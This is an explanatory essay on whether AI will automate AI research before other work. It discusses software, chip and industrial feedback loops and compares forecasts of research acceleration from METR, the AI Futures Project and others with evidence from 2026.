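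*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives further reasons. One is that researchers are highly paid. If an AI worker cost $100 an hour to run, a company would save money by replacing a researcher who costs $300 an hour, but not an office worker who costs $40. Another is that research can tolerate more mistakes than work such as surgery, because a researcher with nine bad ideas and one excellent one is still valuable. The post adds that many other kinds of work must by law be done by a human, while few laws require this for AI research.

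Chip research is partly digital, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to take longer to automate than software research. Its tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge is unwritten and passes from experienced engineers to new ones. Those engineers also work outside the AI companies, which makes it harder to get training data from them. Many ideas for better chips need a physical test, so AI cannot learn from quick trial and error as it does with software.

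Physical work is even harder to automate. According to Forethought, it covers a wider range of tasks than AI research, and companies have far less data on how people do it. An AI company can easily collect a programmer's files and messages, but recording how a technician repairs a pump requires cameras, sensors and the technician's cooperation.

The software loop would have an advantage even if AI automated everything on the same day, because each cycle is shorter. Suppose every cycle makes AI 20 percent better. After three years, a three-month loop would make AI about nine times as good, a one-year loop 1.7 times as good, and a three-year loop 1.2 times as good.

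The delays vary within each loop too. Ord notes that an AI system can redesign the tools around it in seconds, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quickest loops would probably stop producing gains soon, because repeatedly rewriting an agent's tools does little if the model using them stays the same. A company in a hurry would use up the quick improvements first, then train new models, then work on better chips.

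### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the focus on research. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating jobs outside research, though they accept that a technology that could automate all research would be very valuable even if people used it for nothing else.

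Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that formal research has contributed little to economic growth. Output per hour of work in the US grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of that by official estimates, and Erdil and Barnett attribute roughly another 0.2 to public R&D, which brings the total to about 20 percent of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machines, buildings and software. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

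The US invests about $5 trillion a year in physical capital and other assets, while private companies spend about $1 trillion on R&D. Labor matters more than either. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output with respect to labor at about 0.6, roughly five times the figure for R&D. At those values, doubling all labor would raise output by about 52 percent, while doubling research effort would raise it by about 9 percent. If all productivity growth came from research, as Bloom and colleagues assume, doubling research effort would raise output by about 23 percent, still less than half the gain from doubling labor.

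The 20 percent share probably understates the role of research, because companies buy more equipment partly in response to new technology. In a standard growth model with a labor elasticity of 0.6, research that directly adds 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth adds about 0.67 points to growth in output per hour once investment has caught up. That would be about 35 percent of the total.

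The same figures also suggest that research would be a good use of AI workers while they are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so doubling all labor would take about 20 times as many AI workers as doubling research labor. But a given percentage increase in all labor raises output only about five times as much as the same percentage increase in research labor. An extra AI worker could therefore add up to four times as much to output in research as elsewhere.

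Erdil and Barnett reply that most of the benefit of research goes to someone other than the company that pays for it. A business with a limited budget for AI may therefore prefer to automate its accounting. But AI companies can keep a better training method secret, use it in their own products and start the next round of research with a better model, so they have more reason than most businesses to automate research early.

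Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate because it takes much more than abstract reasoning. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job needed reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely. They used GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks in other research jobs and found a similar pattern. They argue that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

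This argument is strong for medical research but weaker for AI research, which involves no toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett say that AI research still requires long projects, coordination with other people and skilled use of a computer. AI was seriously weak at all three in early 2025, but AI companies have since worked hard on them.

Finally, Erdil and Barnett doubt that software research could speed up for long without more chips. Getting more chips for experiments would require AI throughout the chip industry and probably the industries that supply it. The Forum reply points out that Erdil and Barnett do not discuss the chip technology loop, in which AI would improve chips without having to automate factories.

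Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI with Erdil, told Patel in 2025 that talking about an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". He seemed to mean that naming the whole change after one input is misleading, even though steam engines did provide far more power. Besiroglu and Erdil had by then started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation.

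### A slower loop can be stronger

Davidson and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first, even though they think the feedback loop is stronger in physical industry, where robots could keep building more robots without any new ideas.

Chip technology has also improved much faster than investment in it has grown. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Investment doubled about four times and computing power about 20 times, so each doubling of investment brought nearly five doublings of computing power.

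Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, used a similar figure to estimate $r$, the returns to research effort, for chip technology:

| Step | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Past returns to all spending on chip research | 5 |
| Count only the 60 percent of inputs that is thinking | 3 |
| Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI | 6 |
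| The easiest improvements run out | 4 |

They then allow for a further reduction in $r$ because experts think chips are approaching the limits of current technology, but they still expect it to be well above 1. They estimate that $r$ is about 1 for software.

The estimate for chips is less certain than the gap between 4 and 1 suggests. It counts only thinking, so it assumes that extra ideas remain useful even if laboratories and test equipment do not grow with them. For example, if a new way of printing chips needs a prototype machine, having a thousand designs for it instead of ten helps little until someone builds one.

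80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the chip loop, in which revenue buys chips that bring in more revenue, stronger than the evidence for the software loop. Leading AI companies had been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so more computing power seemed to pay for itself. But the algorithms were also improving, so some of the extra revenue came from better software.

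A strong feedback loop can still take years to have a large effect, because $r$ determines whether each doubling takes less time than the last, while the delays determine how long the first one takes. As an invented example, suppose AI automates software research and industry on the same day. Software first doubles in three months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before. Industrial output first doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before.

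| Years since automation | Time for software to double again | Time for industrial output to double again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 6.6 months | 16.8 months |
| 6 | 10.2 months | 9.6 months |
| 9 | 13.8 months | 2.4 months |

In this example, software improves faster than industry for almost six years, even though its feedback loop is too weak to keep it speeding up. After that, industry improves faster. Real industry would eventually reach physical limits, but the example shows how Davidson and MacAskill can hold both views at once.

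The loops would also reinforce each other. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI automates all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth still becomes explosive within six years. This suggests that AI would not have to automate much industrial research before the combined loop became strong.

### What AI was automating by late 2026

The evidence from 2026 fits the software-first view better. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that its staff use AI in almost all coding work, and to varying degrees in coming up with research ideas. They also describe an early system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Extending recent trends, they tentatively suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

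In 2025 Erdil and Barnett pointed out that programmers had been automating parts of research for decades without a dramatic acceleration. This argument weakened once METR found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Erdil and Barnett also expected progress to come mainly from more computing power, but faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up.

Software research at Anthropic sped up before any large wave of job losses. At the time, most executives surveyed still reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firms.

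Chips and physical industry lagged behind software. Sales of AI computing power were growing more slowly than in 2023, so the feedback loops between AI and chips were not yet producing a visible acceleration. Many laboratories were also falling behind on testing ideas.

But Erdil and Barnett's main prediction was about AI doing a researcher's whole job, and people still choose the direction of AI research. Much of what AI has automated at AI companies is programming, which millions of people in other industries do with the same tools. The evidence therefore clearly shows that automation is further along in software than in physical work, but it is much less clear that AI will finish automating AI research before it can do most other office jobs.

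### Warning time

If software research is automated first, the public might have little warning. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which daily life looks normal while 10 million AI researchers work in a data center, and less than a year later there are 300 million, all smarter than people. The earliest signs would appear inside AI companies, in measures such as the share of research that AI completes alone. According to Chan and colleagues, current legal reporting requirements either do not properly cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify which measures companies must report.

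Having little warning would matter most for dangers that people can counter only with physical work. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine within days, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both act as fast as their AI allows.

Even a fast software explosion would probably take months. Davidson and colleagues think a jump to superintelligence within days is very unlikely, because training takes time and computing power is limited.

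If broad automation comes first, people would have clear warning of AI's larger effects. Epoch AI expects several waves of labor market disruption before AI brings explosive growth or large gains in human lifespan. By then, voters and governments would have strong views about AI, and rules that look politically impossible now might pass. 80,000 Hours estimates that this slower path would take 5 to 20 years. It says people who expect the slower path worry more about humans gradually losing influence, while those who expect the faster one worry about a sudden loss of control or a small group seizing power.

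### Who would hold the lead

A software explosion would favor whoever already had the most AI chips and the best algorithms. According to Davidson and colleagues, that would most likely be a company in the US, where most of the chips and leading developers are. Faster progress also turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability, as Ord also points out. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer four months ahead of its rival has just over twice as much. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same four-month lead gives it more than 2,000 times as much.

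The US would find its lead harder to keep if progress depended on better chips, because it would need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all have important parts of the chip industry and could each bargain over access. If progress also depended on building many more factories, mines and power stations, China and the Gulf states would have a better chance. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian governments might expand industry faster, because they can permit construction more easily and may be able to make people save more and consume less.

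A country could therefore lead in industry without having the most capable AI, a possibility Davidson and MacAskill discussed for Forethought. But that would require the software leader's advantage to be fairly small or short-lived, because a leader with far better AI could use it to design robots and factories, or to attack its rivals' computer systems.

Governments may also influence the order. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* argues that automating research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons would add more to a country's power than automating the same amount of ordinary work, even if automating the ordinary work added more to its economy. Competition between states would then speed up research automation.

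### Whether other fields would speed up together

How quickly research in other fields speeds up depends partly on how far a software explosion gets. Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** Software and chip technology are not enough to make progress speed up. Once AI and robots can also build chip factories, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
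- **Bumpy:** Software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst, then slows down. Further acceleration has to wait for better chips and more factories.
- **Rapid:** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking and construction so much that industry speeds up before software slows down.

In the rapid scenario, researchers in most fields would get much better AI at almost the same time, because one general model can work on mathematics, chemistry and engineering. In the bumpy scenario, they would get a smaller improvement, comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and could then wait years for the next one.

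Broad automation would probably change other fields one at a time, as AI learned the tasks that each depends on. Jones and Tonetti show how slowly this could affect the whole economy. In their main projection, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060.

The order also affects which fields benefit most. If AI automates software research first, there could be millions of capable AI researchers years before there are enough robots and laboratories to test their ideas. Mathematics and computing would then advance much faster than medicine and materials science. If AI and robots spread through the economy first, research would accelerate later, but the economy would already be producing equipment much faster when AI researchers arrived, so the experimental sciences would lag less.

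## Forecasts of the speed-up and how they have fared

Forecasters predicted when and by how much AI research would accelerate before anyone could measure the acceleration. By late 2026, some of those forecasts could be compared with results. Several had been too cautious, but in the best-known scenario most events came slightly too early.

### METR's pilot survey

In August 2025 METR (2025) published a small survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether the pace of AI progress would at least triple. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

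The survey asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have increased a millionfold over those six years. Matching that in two years would take growth of a thousandfold a year.

The median expert put the probability of a threefold acceleration at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 percent. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' stayed at about 20, perhaps because many already expected such AI. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some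 superforecasters were still much more sceptical. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 60 percent chance of three years' progress in one year also assumes AI that can replace researchers, so it does not contradict the survey's 20 percent.

With only 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have come out differently with another group.

### Why the survey is hard to score

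METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This does not show whether the survey's threefold acceleration is on course, because the survey requires two full years of fast growth. If effective compute grew at twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to grow at four times the old pace in 2028 to meet the survey's threshold.

The two measurements also use different baselines. The survey compares future progress with 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of four measures, these models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

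Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year until 2024 and about 30-fold a year after that, which is 1.5 times as fast in orders of magnitude. Doubling the later pace would give about thousandfold growth a year, three times the original pace. An acceleration that is twofold against METR's baseline could therefore be threefold against the survey's.

Effective compute is also difficult to measure. The survey defines it as how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using an older model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. To decide whether two models match, a panel of experts would have to judge their economic value, but the panel is hypothetical. METR's 2026 figure comes mainly from benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts between benchmark scores and effective compute by assuming that each tenfold increase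 in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. But it says that treating capability as the product of a single quantity of training compute seems "increasingly fraught".

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about an invented company called OpenBrain. The scenario is based on trends, war games and experience at OpenAI. In it, AI goes from doing all of OpenBrain's coding to superintelligence during 2027. This requires a strong software feedback loop that isn't stalled by a shortage of data or computing power.

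When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for its scenario, but they saw a better than even chance that it would take longer. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of them, the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened. They found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and later revised this to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the first 21 months of the scenario would take 32 months, so the events it set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The scenario had also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project in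 mid-2026, and the Project recorded this as a clear miss.

At that point, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, but three months later it was ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. Little of this reversal can have come from three months of progress. The August comparison relied on rough estimates of how much AI helped researchers, and METR's report replaced these with a much higher estimate.

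### Kwa's model and other extrapolations

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which simplifies the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to eight. Kwa complained that one of the 33, which describes whether AI's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

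Kwa's main equation is a version of the ideas equation:

$$\dot{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure the returns to labor and computing power, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. People do only the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating half the tasks doubles the effect of their work, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100.

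The share $f$ follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, $C$ times $S$, increases. At the middle of Kwa's range for the curve's steepness, going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes about 17 times as much effective compute. Going from 37.5 percent, the middle of the range for January 2026, to 99 percent takes about two million times as much. Kwa assumes that software initially improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate held, automation would reach 99 percent in late 2031. In the full simulations, where growth rates change over time, the median is 2032.

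Some of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never automates quite everything, progress on one task cannot make up for slow progress on another, and AI gains no superhuman judgment about which research to pursue. But Kwa also assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029. The ranges are educated guesses, and Kwa could not test the model on past data because there was so little automation before 2025. The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much AI must improve to automate each further share of the work.

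Later evidence suggests that the model's middle path may be too slow. Cotra estimated that AI had made research labor at Anthropic about ten times as productive, which corresponds to 90 percent automation in Kwa's equation. At the constant 13-fold rate, AI would not reach that level until early 2029. Even a fourfold gain, or 75 percent automation, would be about a year ahead of that schedule.

The AI Futures Project has an even simpler method for forecasting an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method takes the current speed-up from AI in coding, subtracts 1, and assumes the result doubles at regular intervals until the speed-up reaches 20 times. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2 times and a doubling time of 5 months. The first row of the table uses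 those guesses, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x (low end of a METR trial) | 5 months | April 2030 |

The forecast date shifts by two and a half years depending on how much AI was already helping, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

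Chan and colleagues forecast that AI will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, assuming that recent trends continue and that success on test tasks carries over to real research. This is a less demanding milestone than the one Kwa forecasts for 2032. Both forecasts could be right, because AI could complete many long projects while people still did much more than 1 percent of the work.

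### Predictions that came due in 2026

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, whereas their survey answers implied a factor of four. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2, since progress also depends on computing power.

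METR's best guess in November was well above Greenblatt's range, so the forecast was probably too low. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, its effect would be about 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range. The forecast would also be closer if it was for the year's average, because the effect was probably smaller in the spring.

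In October 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as Ammon News reports in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

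OpenAI both chose this definition and judged the result, and the definition sets no required success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did much better at checking training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. An intern who works under direction can ask for help, so these results don't refute OpenAI's claim, but they suggest that the system was far from reliable on tasks lasting several days.

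The 2028 target is harder to meet. In September, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward three times in 2026, though only slightly in August. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. In November Lifland and colleagues all forecast a harder milestone than the automated coder, a "superhuman AI researcher" able to replace a company's entire human research staff. They expected it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

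The November forecasts rest on several calculations. If the recent pace of progress continues, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's data on how much of its work AI does gives late 2027, and extending the trend in its staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Most of the data come from Anthropic, so these results are not independent. If the company made an unusual jump in 2026, several of the calculations would be wrong in the same direction.

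Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations from their main model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. In those simulations, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up that large had a less than 4 percent chance. A result that unlikely suggests the model may be wrong, in which case the few simulations that matched are a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

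Cotra makes a similar extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this extrapolation naive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but one of Tadepalli's objections is that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI contributed less than METR guessed, and progress could slow when the supply of chips for experiments stops growing so fast.

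The other objection is that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often argue that AI will lack data on other kinds of work, and faster research at Anthropic does not show otherwise. This objection hardly affects the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but applies mainly to a further forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

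### Forecasts of broader change

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts answer different questions. An AI that replaces AI researchers has to master one kind of work, while the panel's AI has to master every occupation, so the panel's date depends on the occupation that takes longest. The forecast about white-collar work is a much closer comparison, and most of the gap there reflects disagreement. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, but the report moved Lifland and Kokotajlo's own forecasts by a few years, so the timing can explain only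 part of a difference of about two decades. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

In METR's pilot survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar chances of a threefold acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. They disagreed about the chances of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap did not disappear even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration in AI. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events.

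In surveys published in October 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and US adults about a milestone that is easier in one respect. Among the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Both groups answered in August and largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about the future. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to work there, and many of the staff would profit if they were right.

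The Anthropic staff's forecast for 2030 and the panel's forecast for 2050 can both be right, because they predict different things. A single discovery in chemistry would fulfil the first, while the second requires AI to at least match good teachers and managers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on benchmarks. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That meant solving five of only 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The institute found similar underestimates on three older benchmarks. These underestimates are a reason to move the panel's forecast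 of 2050 somewhat earlier, but not by any particular number of years, because AI can do well on a benchmark long before it can do a whole job.
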